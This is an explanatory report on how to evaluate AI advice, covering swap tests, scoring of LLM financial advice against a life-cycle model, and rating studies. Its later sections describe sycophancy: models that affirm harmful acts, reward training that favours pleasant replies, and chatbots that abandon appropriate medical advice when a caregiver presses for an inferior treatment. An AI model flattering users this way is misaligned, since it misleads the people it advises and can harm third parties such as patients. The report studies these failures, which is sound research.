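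Some compression is right when a forecaster lacks important facts about someone, because a guess far from the average would usually be further off. If a forecaster makes the best use of information that explains a share *R*² of the variation between people, the spread of its forecasts will be *R* times the real spread. GPT-5.6 Luna's spread was 40% of the real one, which would be ideal if its information explained 16% of the variation. Gemini's was 76%, which would be ideal at about 57%. Gemini's wider spread is an advantage only if Gemini puts the right people at the extremes, and we can't tell that from the spread alone.

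Compression does harm when someone treats the forecasts as people's actual scores. A government that used them to count citizens with very low life satisfaction could badly misjudge the number. An adviser can make the same mistake with one person, by telling Nadia that her life satisfaction would be 7 in the new city when the forecast should be "probably between 5 and 9".

### Separating the two kinds of knowledge

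The easiest test is to score the system against a prediction for the average person on the same cases. That prediction can be the most common answer among the other participants, or the same model's answer when it is run without any information about the person. A model given only demographic facts, such as age, sex and income, is a stricter comparison because its predictions also reflect what similar people prefer.

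In the invented test with 200 job offers, the chatbot matched 150 actual choices and the siblings matched 130. Suppose 140 of the 200 people accepted. Predicting "go" for everyone would then have scored 140, so the chatbot's lead is 20 cases over the siblings but only ten over the average-person prediction.

Scoring unusual people separately shows more. Here they are the 60 who declined:

| Judge | Right about the 140 who accepted | Right about the 60 who declined | Total |
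|---|---|---|---|
| Always "go" | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| Chatbot | 130 | 20 | 150 |
| Siblings | 85 | 45 | 130 |

The siblings have the lowest total, but they recognised three-quarters of the people who would stay, while the chatbot recognised only a third. If both groups count equally, the siblings average 68%, the chatbot 63% and the rule 50%. A tester has to look at both groups, because a judge who knew nothing about these people and always said "stay" would be right about all 60 who declined.

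Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found a case of this problem in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They had models fill in a personality questionnaire for 125 Facebook users after reading their posts. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.50 on a five-point scale, lower than the 0.68 for scores drawn at random from a large population. But its error was about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest openness and about 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. The users' median openness score was 4.25, so a model could do well on average by predicting high openness for nearly everyone. Another model, Gemma, had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts.

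Drawing scores at random is also an easy baseline to beat, for the same reason that another person's choice matches yours less often than the majority's does. If scores follow a bell curve, drawing at random gives an average error about 40% larger than always guessing the mean does. The models Di Cursi and colleagues tested are all old, and newer ones may well infer more from the posts.

The file-swap test checks more directly whether a system uses what it knows about a person. The tester asks the system to predict Nadia's choices with her own file, with a stranger's file in its place, and with no file, then compares the scores. If the system scores 75% with her file, 70% with no file and 62% with the stranger's file, it has learnt something useful from her file. If it scores only 70% with her file, it has learnt nothing useful from it. The score would still drop to 62% after the swap, because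 a stranger's file can mislead the system, so the tester needs the no-file score to tell the two cases apart.

The choice of stranger also matters. If the file of another 34-year-old accountant with the same income gives 74%, four of the five points gained from Nadia's file come from facts about her group. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses several such controls, replacing a user's records with other users' records on similar matters, a random user's records, or someone else's entire profile. *PRIME* (2025), which describes a method for tailoring LLMs to their users, reports that every score fell after such a swap. Its tests also leave out questions that two small models could often answer without the user's history, so that general knowledge contributes less to the scores.

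*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, November 2026) reports a large swap test that shows how easily knowledge of a group can be mistaken for knowledge of an individual. The test used two US surveys with about 2,500 respondents and mainly covered eleven models that anyone can download. For each question, the model received eight of the respondent's other answers, along with the respondent's own demographic profile, a random respondent's profile, or no profile. The correct profile improved predictions for individuals by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other.

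The profile had a much stronger effect on differences between groups. In the first survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the typical model's predictions differed by 51 points between people labelled with those incomes, and by 2 points between people who really had them. The eight real answers in the prompt barely influenced this difference. A conventional statistical model given the same swapped profiles also relied on the labels, but it made more use of people's real answers.

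Labels worked better for people's circumstances than for their attitudes. With the correct profiles, the typical model reproduced 76% of the real group differences in matters such as savings and debts, but only 22% of those in attitudes. Models also predicted some differences in the wrong direction. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, yet seven of the eleven models put atheists higher. The conventional model reproduced 77% of the differences in attitudes, so the profiles did contain useful information about them. But it was trained on other people's answers to the same questions, and an adviser facing a new question wouldn't have those answers. Even the best models in the study, including the commercial ones, reproduced only about 60% of all the group differences in that survey,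 compared with 82% for the conventional model.

Nadia's chatbot could fail in the same way by recommending what it associates with 34-year-old accountants while quoting details from her messages. A tester could check by keeping her messages the same and changing only her age and job. If the advice changes when nothing relevant to the move has changed, the chatbot is relying on her age and job.

### Inferring motives from a person's records

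A person's records may contain better evidence than an interview if someone can work out why the person acted as they did. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to infer those reasons. It starts with plain observations, such as that a user asked for a more theoretical draft of a paper and then rejected it as pretentious. An LLM groups observations that recur or conflict and proposes a motive for each group. It then groups these motives in the same way and proposes further ones, which draw on behaviour from different days and settings.

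The same behaviour can have several explanations. Someone who spends a morning on administrative work may be taking on too much if they also volunteer for extra duties, or avoiding something if important tasks remain unfinished. This is a practical version of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot be solved from behaviour alone. The LLM chooses between explanations using assumptions about people in general, which may be wrong for an unusual person.

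The evaluation collected 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3. The proposed motives scored 1.17 for depth, compared with −0.37 for the output of an earlier system that mostly describes what users do. They scored 1.30 for accuracy, somewhat below the earlier system's 1.72, as one might expect, since it's easier to be right about what someone did than why. Zhao and colleagues then had an assistant observe 12 people's computer use for at least four days and suggest things it could do for them. Suggestions based on motives got better ratings for meeting people's underlying needs and were just as useful right away.

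Such a system might detect that Nadia has accepted three earlier offers within hours of a deadline and twice tried to withdraw. It could then ask her whether she wants this job or mainly wants the decision to be over. That question gets closer to her real interests than a prediction that she will accept, and she can correct the system if it is wrong.

Her agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves as accurate. "You sometimes put off what matters most to you" would fit almost anyone. The file swap can also control for this. A tester can show people some motives inferred from their own records and some from a stranger's, ask them to rate each one without knowing its source, and count only the difference between the two sets of ratings.

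## Scoring saving and investment advice against an economic model

Evaluators can use an outside norm, such as economists' life cycle model, to show that someone who reaches 60 with nothing saved has saved too little. If they used the person's actual choices as the standard, they would find no mistake.

### The life cycle model

The model follows one person from a first job until death. Each year the person sees what they have earned and how their investments have done, then decides how much to spend and where to keep the rest. They don't know whether they will have a job next year, what stocks will return or how long they will live. The best plan gets the most value from a lifetime of spending, averaged over all these possible futures:

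maximise E[*u*(*c*₀) + *β* *s*₁ *u*(*c*₁) + *β*² *s*₂ *u*(*c*₂) + …]

Here *c*ₜ is spending in year *t*, *s*ₜ is the chance of still being alive then, and E is the average over possible futures. The discount factor *β* measures patience. At 0.96, satisfaction next year counts for 4% less than satisfaction now. The function *u* turns spending into satisfaction, and economists usually choose

*u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − *γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

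where a higher *γ* means a stronger dislike of risk. At *γ* = 5.3, for example, a person would accept about 46,500 for certain in place of a coin toss between spending 40,000 and 80,000. The person can't borrow, so next year's savings are whatever they didn't spend this year plus the return on it.

Some advice follows from almost any version of the model. People should save in good years so that they needn't cut back sharply when they lose a job or retire. They should own diversified stock funds, which earn more on average than cash or bonds. They should also hold a smaller percentage of their savings in stocks later in life, because a young worker's future pay is like a large, fairly safe investment. Suppose someone wants 40% of their total wealth, including future pay, in stocks. At 30, with 50,000 in savings and 900,000 in future pay, they would put all their savings in stocks and still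 fall short of 40%. At 60, with 600,000 in savings and 200,000 in future pay, they would want 320,000 in stocks, or 53% of their savings.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, used this model to assess the advice LLMs give ordinary people. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to divide savings between stocks and safer options. The 952 sets of messages they kept averaged 97 words, and nearly a quarter contained no figures.

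They then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22, retire at 65 and die by 90, with job losses, pay and market returns drawn from US data. Every year, the program matches each simulated person with a respondent of similar age, income and job status. It replaces the figures in the respondent's messages with the simulated person's own and sends the result to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from 2025. A second, smaller model turns the reply into dollar amounts, which the simulated person follows exactly. The program then draws that year's pay and returns at random.

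In the paper's worked example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has saved $24,380. The messages come from someone who struggles to justify spending money and wants to go out more. GPT-5.2 recommends automatically investing 15% to 25% of pay and moving $300 to $600 a month into an account called "FUN", to spend on enjoyment. The second model converts this advice into $44,378 of spending, $12,445 for stock funds and $5,400 for safe assets. The $5,400 looks like a mistake because it is exactly twelve times $450, the midpoint of the monthly fun money. The simulated person seems to be saving the money that GPT-5.2 recommended spending on enjoyment.

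Mistakes like this would make the advice look thriftier than it is. As a check, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 all of each person's figures and had it return dollar amounts itself. Spending and stock holdings over the life cycle were very similar, so the conversion probably explains little of the overall pattern.

Debt is a more serious problem. "Debt" is one of the most common words in people's messages, but the simulation has no borrowing, and its conversion rules count debt repayments as spending. If GPT-5.2 recommends paying off a credit card at 20% interest before investing, the simulation treats this as advice to spend, even though it may be the best advice that person could get.

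### What happens to people who follow the advice

A third of the respondents owned no stocks, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000. Among simulated people who follow GPT-5.2's advice, nearly everyone has more than $10,000 by age 30, and at least 99% own stocks from then until retirement. They hold most of their stocks through diversified funds, and the percentage of their money in stocks declines after about age 45. The advice therefore moves people towards all of the theory's broad recommendations, although nobody trained GPT-5.2 to give good financial advice.

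The size of the improvement depends on people following the advice every year from age 22. When Choukhmane and colleagues applied a single year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the share who owned stocks rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. The simulation also leaves out things the respondents had lived through, such as divorces and medical bills, so better advice alone would probably not have raised their savings to the level of the simulated people's.

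The advice fits the model less well in detail:

| Average for simulated people | Following GPT-5.2 | Model's best plan |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending, employed, aged 22–29 | $34,600 | $25,500 |
| Yearly spending, employed, aged 60–64 | $53,400 | $99,200 |
| Savings, employed, aged 60–64 | $2.15 million | $1.32 million |
| Yearly spending, unemployed, aged 40–49 | $21,500 | $48,600 |
| Savings, unemployed, aged 40–49 | $488,000 | $583,000 |
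| Percentage in stocks, employed, aged 22–29 | 45% | 86% |
| Percentage in stocks, employed, aged 60–64 | 59% | 57% |

The worst advice is for people who lose their jobs. Their income falls by about half, and GPT-5.2 tells them to cut their spending by about as much. Under this advice, unemployed people in their forties live on roughly their unemployment benefit while holding an average of $488,000 in savings, though the richest raise that average. Savings are meant for this situation, and in the economic model people draw on them and barely cut their spending.

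Under the advice, retired people also spend their savings too slowly. More than 98% of yearly withdrawals are 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb, but almost nobody in the model withdraws so little. To reproduce the advice, the researchers had to set *β* to 1.034, which means satisfaction next year counts for more than satisfaction now. Over thirty years this compounds, so a 35-year-old would value satisfaction at 65 about 2.7 times as much as satisfaction today.

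GPT-5.2 also rarely tells people to rebalance. Suppose someone wants 60% in stocks and has $60,000 in stocks and $40,000 in bonds. If stocks gain 20%, they make up about 64% of the total, and the person should move about $4,800 from stocks into bonds to return to 60%. GPT-5.2 mostly advises on where to put new savings, so the portfolios of people who follow its advice drift almost one for one with the market. Real households undo about half of the drift. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave much the same advice as GPT-5.2 on all these points.

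### Whether better questions help

The researchers also wrote their own prompt, which lists the person's age, job, income and balances, gives assumptions about taxes and returns, and tells GPT-5.2 to act in the client's best interest as an adviser trained in life cycle planning. With this prompt, spending falls less after a job loss and recovers faster, and retired people spend more of their savings. The implied *β* drops to a more believable 0.99. Choukhmane and colleagues reported in their March draft that the share of withdrawals at or below 4% of savings fell from 98% to 9%. The prompt did not improve rebalancing.

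The extra facts can't explain much of this, because GPT-5.2 had the same facts in the check without the second model, and its advice after a job loss hardly changed. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* put the same investment problem to leading models in 21 countries and also found that they failed to account for a household's balance sheet, even when the question included it. LLMs do respond to what people say about their worries and wishes. GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 points more of income when a message mentioned inflation or recession, and about 10 points less when it mentioned hardship. In *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues tested 32 LLMs on 64 investor profiles and found that the models generally accounted for important investor characteristics.

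The improvement more likely comes from the prompt's instructions and assumptions. In the prompt, the client is single, has no dependants and does not care about wealth after death. The life cycle model makes the same assumptions, so the prompt partly reveals how the researchers will score the answer. Spending nearly everything by 90 suits that client, but not someone who wants to leave money to a daughter. GPT-5.2 can evidently apply a good deal of the theory, but it doesn't do so fully unless someone asks, and most people don't know to ask.

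### Different advice for different people

To test how much the wording of people's questions affects their wealth, the researchers reran the simulation with messages from one group at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. Messages from women led to 4.1% less wealth at age 60 than messages from men, a difference of about $60,000. Messages from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong also led to 4.1% less wealth than messages from those who got them all right. In both cases the main reason was a lower percentage in stocks. Messages from people who hadn't used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth than messages from those who had, because GPT-5.2 told them to save less.

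Women might get different advice because they write different messages or because GPT-5.2 treats women differently. To separate these causes, the researchers took the 83% of message sets that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. When the label was the same, GPT-5.2 recommended putting 0.96 percentage points less in diversified stock funds that year in response to women's messages than to men's. When the message was the same, labeling the writer a woman lowered the recommendation by 0.54 points. About two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point difference therefore came from what people wrote, and one-third from how the model responded to the gender label. Labels for race had no clear effect, though GPT-5.2 might still react to subtler signs of race, such as names or dialect.

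Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* applies the two-thirds figure to the gap in wealth. But the experiment measured one year's recommendations, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as a breakdown of the lifetime gap. A half-point difference is too small for any one user to notice. When GPT-5.2 answered the same messages five times, its recommended percentage in stocks typically varied by 6.5 points (one standard deviation). Random variation tends to cancel out over a lifetime of advice, but a consistent difference between men and women does not.

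Some difference in advice to women and men might be justified. Choukhmane told Vereckey that women and men differ in life expectancy and income risk, and that there is no agreed benchmark for how advice should reflect this. The life cycle model can't provide one, because it uses the same chances of survival and of losing a job for both.

### How good are human advisers?

The study compares following GPT-5.2's advice with what people already do, so it doesn't measure a capability gap between GPT-5.2 and professional advisers. A tester could measure that gap by giving advisers the same 952 sets of messages, running their answers through the same simulation and subtracting their fees.

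Professional advice is a weaker baseline than one might expect. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) cites research in which advisers misjudge what clients need and recommend expensive funds that do badly. Some advisers earn more from selling such funds, but many also buy them themselves, which suggests that they believe the funds are good. Removing the conflict of interest would not correct that mistaken belief.

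Advisers also tend to recommend what they would choose for themselves. Baeckström and Matkovskyy surveyed 190 private-banking advisers in Western Europe and found that those with more of their own money in stocks had clients with more in stocks. This could be because clients pick advisers who share their tastes, so the researchers had every adviser choose one of seven portfolios for each of the same ten fictional clients. Even then, advisers who took more risk themselves were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. *Do Financial Advisors Have Different Beliefs than Lay People?* (2024) found that professionals paid more attention than lay people to the client's circumstances, but were also more influenced by their own income and dislike of risk.

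A later version of the ten-client study tested nine LLMs on the same cases. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most of the LLMs were more cautious than the advisers. Some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers. The advisers' average recommendation would turn £100,000 into an expected £230,700 over 20 years, compared with £189,100 for the most cautious LLM setup. But a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would reduce the £230,700 to £190,300, only £1,200 more than the LLM setup. The result doesn't show that the advisers understood their clients better, because the clients were all wealthy and scoring by expected wealth favours riskier portfolios.

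AI advice could also develop conflicts of interest. Products from the fund company Vanguard appeared in 7% of GPT-5.2's replies, although hardly anyone had mentioned them. In *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026), De Silva called these recommendations reasonable but said developers may have an incentive to steer people towards certain products. Quartz (2026) reports that a separate study raised the concern that AI tools have no legal duty to act in the user's interest.

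### How far to trust the standard

How the model scores advice depends on the preferences the tester assumes. Suppose someone spends $54,000 a year for four years and $21,500 in a fifth, after losing a job. Ignoring discounting, a person with *γ* = 5.3 would value this the same as spending $30,700 every year, and a person with *γ* = 2 the same as $41,500 every year. Spreading the same money evenly would give either of them $47,500 a year, so both would be better off, but the first would gain far more. The criticism of GPT-5.2's advice on job loss is therefore fairly secure, since almost anyone with ample savings would want to use some of them.

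Its advice on how much to save is harder to fault. Under the model's best plan in the table, people live on $25,500 a year in their twenties and spend nearly four times as much in their early sixties, which many people would reasonably refuse. Someone who fears the cost of a nursing home, or wants to leave money to their children, may also have good reason to die with large savings. The respondents rarely mentioned bequests, but they wrote only about a hundred words each.

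The simulated people also follow advice exactly. If real clients save only half of what an adviser recommends, an adviser who wants them to save 10% should perhaps recommend 20%. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for GPT-5.2's caution. In their simulation, the 20% recommendation would score as excessive, even if it led real people to save the right amount.

Advice that fits the theory exactly may still be bad for the person, because only spending counts in the model. If Nadia's two jobs are equally secure, the move scores higher because she could spend about 2,000 more a year.

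## Ratings of advice and the problem of flattery

No economic model can score advice about whether Nadia should leave her sister and her choir, or about how someone can stop procrastinating. For questions like these, testers usually show people several replies and ask which is best. Ratings are cheap and quick to collect, and they work for any subject. But raters see only the text, not what happens to the person who follows the advice. They may rate advice highly because it is wise, well written, or what they hoped to hear.

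### Reddit comments against two language models

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Gives Advice*, took 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. They collected four replies to each post: the comment with the most votes, another highly voted comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models. Each of 161 raters read two posts and their replies without knowing who had written each reply. They rated each reply on six statements, such as whether it was likely to be effective and whether it seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with giving objective guidance, and then ranked the four replies to each post.

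Raters ranked both models clearly above both human comments, and the models' lead grew when raters ranked the replies by long-term benefit. GPT-4o got slightly better ratings than GPT-5 on everything except sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's good. The raters ranked the two models about equally overall, and GPT-4o's small lead on long-term benefit could be chance.

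Kumar and colleagues call the raters "experts", though they admit the word may not strictly apply. The raters were members of a paid survey site who said they worked in jobs such as teaching, human resources, counselling or personal training. Nobody checked whether the raters' advice works. The human replies they judged were unpaid comments by strangers, so the study doesn't show how a counsellor who spent an hour on each post would have done.

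The ranking by long-term benefit is still a guess. Raters had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for a few months, but people who post on a self-discipline forum may struggle to do that. The raters also had no feedback, since nobody found out what the posters did or whether it helped.

Length may explain part of the models' lead. In a second experiment with 25 of the posts, the top Reddit comments averaged 113 words and GPT-4o's replies 191. The researchers had an LLM improve the Reddit comments in two ways. One version filled gaps that the LLM found and averaged 317 words. The other followed suggestions from the earlier raters and stayed at about 120 words. A new group of 49 raters compared these versions with two edited versions of GPT-4o's reply. They ranked the long Reddit version best overall and the short one last. The long version may have contained more useful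 advice, or the raters may have mistaken length for thoroughness.

### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers use the same kind of rating to train LLMs. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when a rater can check the answer at once, as with code that either runs or doesn't. For a decision like Nadia's, the result takes months to appear, so the rater has to rely on an immediate reaction instead.

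A small calculation shows how this can go wrong. Developers often fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r* so that the scores predict which of two replies raters will prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Suppose raters favour replies that are useful and also, without meaning to, replies that are pleasant. One reply to Nadia points out that higher rent will take most of her raise. It scores 3 for usefulness and 0 for pleasantness. Another congratulates her and drafts the email, scoring 2 for usefulness and 1.5 for pleasantness. The second reply's total is 0.5 higher, so raters prefer it 62% of the time. The reward model learns the totals from the raters' choices, which don't show how much of each total came from pleasantness. Training then pushes the LLM towards the highest-scoring replies. A mild preference among raters can therefore become a strong tendency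 in the LLM, although developers usually limit how far this training can change it.

Commercial incentives push in the same direction, because a company can see at once whether users come back but rarely learns whether they regretted a decision. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that comfort shows up in ratings immediately, while users' tolerance for disagreement with other people would fall too slowly to show up. Both papers base their arguments on other people's research, and neither tests a model trained on later outcomes.

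### How common flattery is and what it does

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 LLMs affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study used 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

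The 49% seems to be the average of three percentage-point gaps between models and people. On requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models about 48 points more. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time and people 0%, because the researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the poster. The models affirmed 47% of the harmful acts. These rates exclude the majority of replies, which took no clear position. Cheng and colleagues also counted those replies in other ways and report that the models still affirmed users far more than people did.

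They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version to treat the person's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat it as the opposite, according to the preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Compared with people who talked to the disapproving version, those who talked to the flattering one:

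- felt 25% more in the right (about one point on a seven-point scale);
- were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour;
- rated the replies 9% higher for quality, and trusted the model more;
- were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

The effects on judgement were larger when people read about an invented conflict. The effects were no weaker when people knew the reply came from an AI, even though they trusted it less than the same reply labelled as human.

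In the invented conflicts, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so refusing to apologise was probably a mistake. But nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and someone who always gives in to a domineering friend may be better off apologising less.

The experiments also had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference may come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, made one by using a second LLM call to remove the validating language from each reply. In their test with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a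 neutral one did. They didn't measure exactly the same outcomes as Cheng and colleagues, but the result suggests that flattery alone has a smaller effect than the comparison with a disapproving model implies.

In a longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that ratings and outcomes moved in opposite directions. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it 12 times in three weeks. People with the flattering version found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral version did, and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they ended up slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They were more likely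 to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) shows that satisfaction ratings can rank the most accurate version of a model last. The study first tested GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a wrong answer. Accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% for the ordinary model and 9% for a version told to put agreement first. About 400 people then talked with one of the versions about policy questions or emails they were writing. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other two. Ratings of the ordinary and agreement-first versions did not differ significantly, but with about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference. The conversations people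 rated were also not about the factual questions used to measure accuracy.

### When a caregiver wants the wrong treatment

Flattery can also harm someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose Nadia asks a chatbot about her father's care and says she prefers a treatment that is worse for him. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this situation in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (October 2026), using 450 invented cases involving older adults, children and animals. For each case, they used clinical guidelines to identify a suitable treatment and an inferior one. An LLM played the caregiver for up to five rounds, and another LLM judged whether the advice was still appropriate.

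The table covers only cases where the model gave appropriate advice at first to a caregiver with no stated preference. It shows how often the advice became inappropriate by the fifth round.

| Model | No stated preference | Caregiver prefers the inferior treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 70% |
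| Kimi K2.5 | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 41% | 75% |

When the caregiver wanted the inferior treatment, Claude Sonnet 5's first reply was inappropriate in 7% of cases, but the figure reached 42% after one more message. A test with only one question would have missed most of these inappropriate replies. In one conversation about a baby who was spitting up milk, the model offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine while still explaining its objections.

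The models gave in about as much when the patient asked for the inferior treatment as when an adult child did. When a caregiver pressed for it, only 13% of the replies where the advice first went wrong included a question about the patient's wishes or a suggestion to check them.

The percentages in the table are probably too high. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations, and each agreed with the AI judge about as often as they agreed with each other. But in matched conversations, a preference for the inferior treatment raised the failure rate by 47 points under the judge's ratings but by only 20 and 17 points under the trainees' ratings. The scoring is also strict, because one inappropriate reply counts as a failure even if the model would have corrected itself in the next.

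Telling the models to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the children's cases, with caregivers who pressed for the inferior treatment in various ways, the instruction cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 57% to 42% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40% to 32%.

### AI judges and the people who write their criteria

AI judges can score thousands of conversations that would take people months to read, but they have biases. An LLM tends to favour its own output over text of the same quality from another source, so a tester who has a model compare its own advice with a counsellor's could find a capability gap that doesn't exist. Using a different model as the judge helps, but it may share some of the same biases. In the caregiver study, the judge was GPT-6 Luna, and the two models with the lowest failure rates came from the same developer as the judge. Those models may be better, but the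 result would be more convincing if a second judge from another company agreed.

An AI judge also needs somebody to write its criteria. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring method) for how well a model balances honesty and support over a conversation. Its ten rules draw on research into honest and supportive conversation. Seven concern sycophancy. For example, the model should hold its position under pressure but change it when the user produces new evidence. The other three require the model to acknowledge what the user has said about their feelings or situation, describe it accurately and leave personal decisions to the user.

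In their example, a team leader is angry that a colleague missed a deadline and believes it was deliberate. A model breaks a sycophancy rule if it agrees without evidence, and a support rule if it corrects the team leader but ignores the anger. An older benchmark, *ELEPHANT*, uses emotional validation as one measure of sycophancy, so saying "that sounds frustrating" before disagreeing could count against a model there but in its favour on *FIGS*. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models and found that they tended to give in under sustained pressure, or to become cold when told to prioritise accuracy.

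The 500 scenarios are harder than ordinary conversations because the researchers made two versions of each and, when another model failed on only one, kept that one. Failure rates on *FIGS* therefore don't measure how often models flatter people in everyday use. LLMs also wrote the scenarios, played the users and scored the results. A high score means that an AI judge thought the model followed ten sensible rules. It doesn't show whether people who get such replies make better decisions.

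### Making ratings more informative

**Blind and length-matched answers.** Hiding the source isn't enough if raters can recognise an AI's style. Kumar and colleagues' raters identified the models' replies as AI-written far more often than the human ones, though they still preferred them. A tester can have one editor put all the replies into the same format, set a word limit, such as 150, and ask raters afterwards to guess the source. If the AI's lead disappears among raters who guessed wrong, their ratings probably depended on who they thought had written each reply.

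A test for flattery needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong. With 100 of each, a model that always agrees and a model that always objects would both get 100 of the 200 right. With only the cases where the user is wrong, the model that always objects would get a perfect score. Stanford University (2026) reports that Cheng's team could make a model more critical just by telling it to begin its answer with "wait a minute". A tester would also need cases where the user is right to check that this instruction doesn't make the model object to those users too.

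Suppose Nadia tells a chatbot that her sister is being selfish, and her sister, in a separate chat, complains that Nadia is abandoning the family. If the chatbot tells each of them that she is right and the other is wrong, it has contradicted itself. Naveed and Fain used paired stories like this to count how often a model cleared both sides of blame. Clearing both isn't always a mistake, since sometimes nobody has done anything wrong. A tester could also have the sister rate the advice Nadia received. A low rating might mean only that the advice went against the sister's own interests, but if both women think the advice is fair, it probably wasn't flattery.

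The tester asks Nadia to rate the advice on the day she gets it, then again after a month and a year. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking later about regret and progress towards the person's goals. If flattering replies start with higher ratings than honest ones and later fall below them, the tester learns how misleading the first ratings were. Late ratings can also mislead, because people defend choices they can't undo, unhappy people may stop answering, and good advice sometimes turns out badly. They also can't show how Nadia would have fared without the advice, which takes a comparison group. In one randomised trial, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

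## Measuring what happens to people after they take advice

Later well-being is the most direct of the four standards, because if advice makes Nadia's life go better, it served her, whatever raters thought of it on the day. It is also the hardest to use. A new manager, a bad back or a love affair in the year after a move can each change how she feels far more than one conversation did. Suppose people's life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a scale of 0 to 10, and good advice adds 0.2 points. That effect, 0.1 standard deviations, is too small to detect in any one person. How she rates her life also depends on her mood at the time and on what she thinks the researcher hopes to hear.

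Nobody can observe the life a person didn't choose, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the average effect of advice on a group. If a coin toss decides which of 2,000 people with job offers receive advice, the two groups will be much alike beforehand, so the difference between their later averages estimates that effect. A difference of zero could mean that the advice affected nobody, or that it helped half of the people who received it and hurt the other half equally.

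### One conversation, two or three weeks later

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in which people followed an AI's advice without being better off. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults. Each person picked health, careers or relationships and answered questions about a problem in that area. Most then discussed the problem with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group, about one person in nine, discussed a hobby or interest with the same model.

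The researchers randomly assigned everyone outside the control group to one of eight versions of the adviser. The versions differed in how much their instructions stressed safety, whether those instructions called for concrete steps, and whether the model could see the person's details and questionnaire answers. Participants filled in questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% returned for the last round. The researchers combined ten questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, anxiety, sleep and work, into one well-being score.

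A version from August 2026 is nearly three times as large. It covers 6,474 people and adds two models, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), an article on the Japanese news site ITmedia.

| | November 2025 version | August 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,302 | 6,474 |
| Models | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | 74.6% to 79.3%, depending on the group |
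| Followed advice on a hobby | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Well-being straight after, compared with the hobby group | Lower | Lower |
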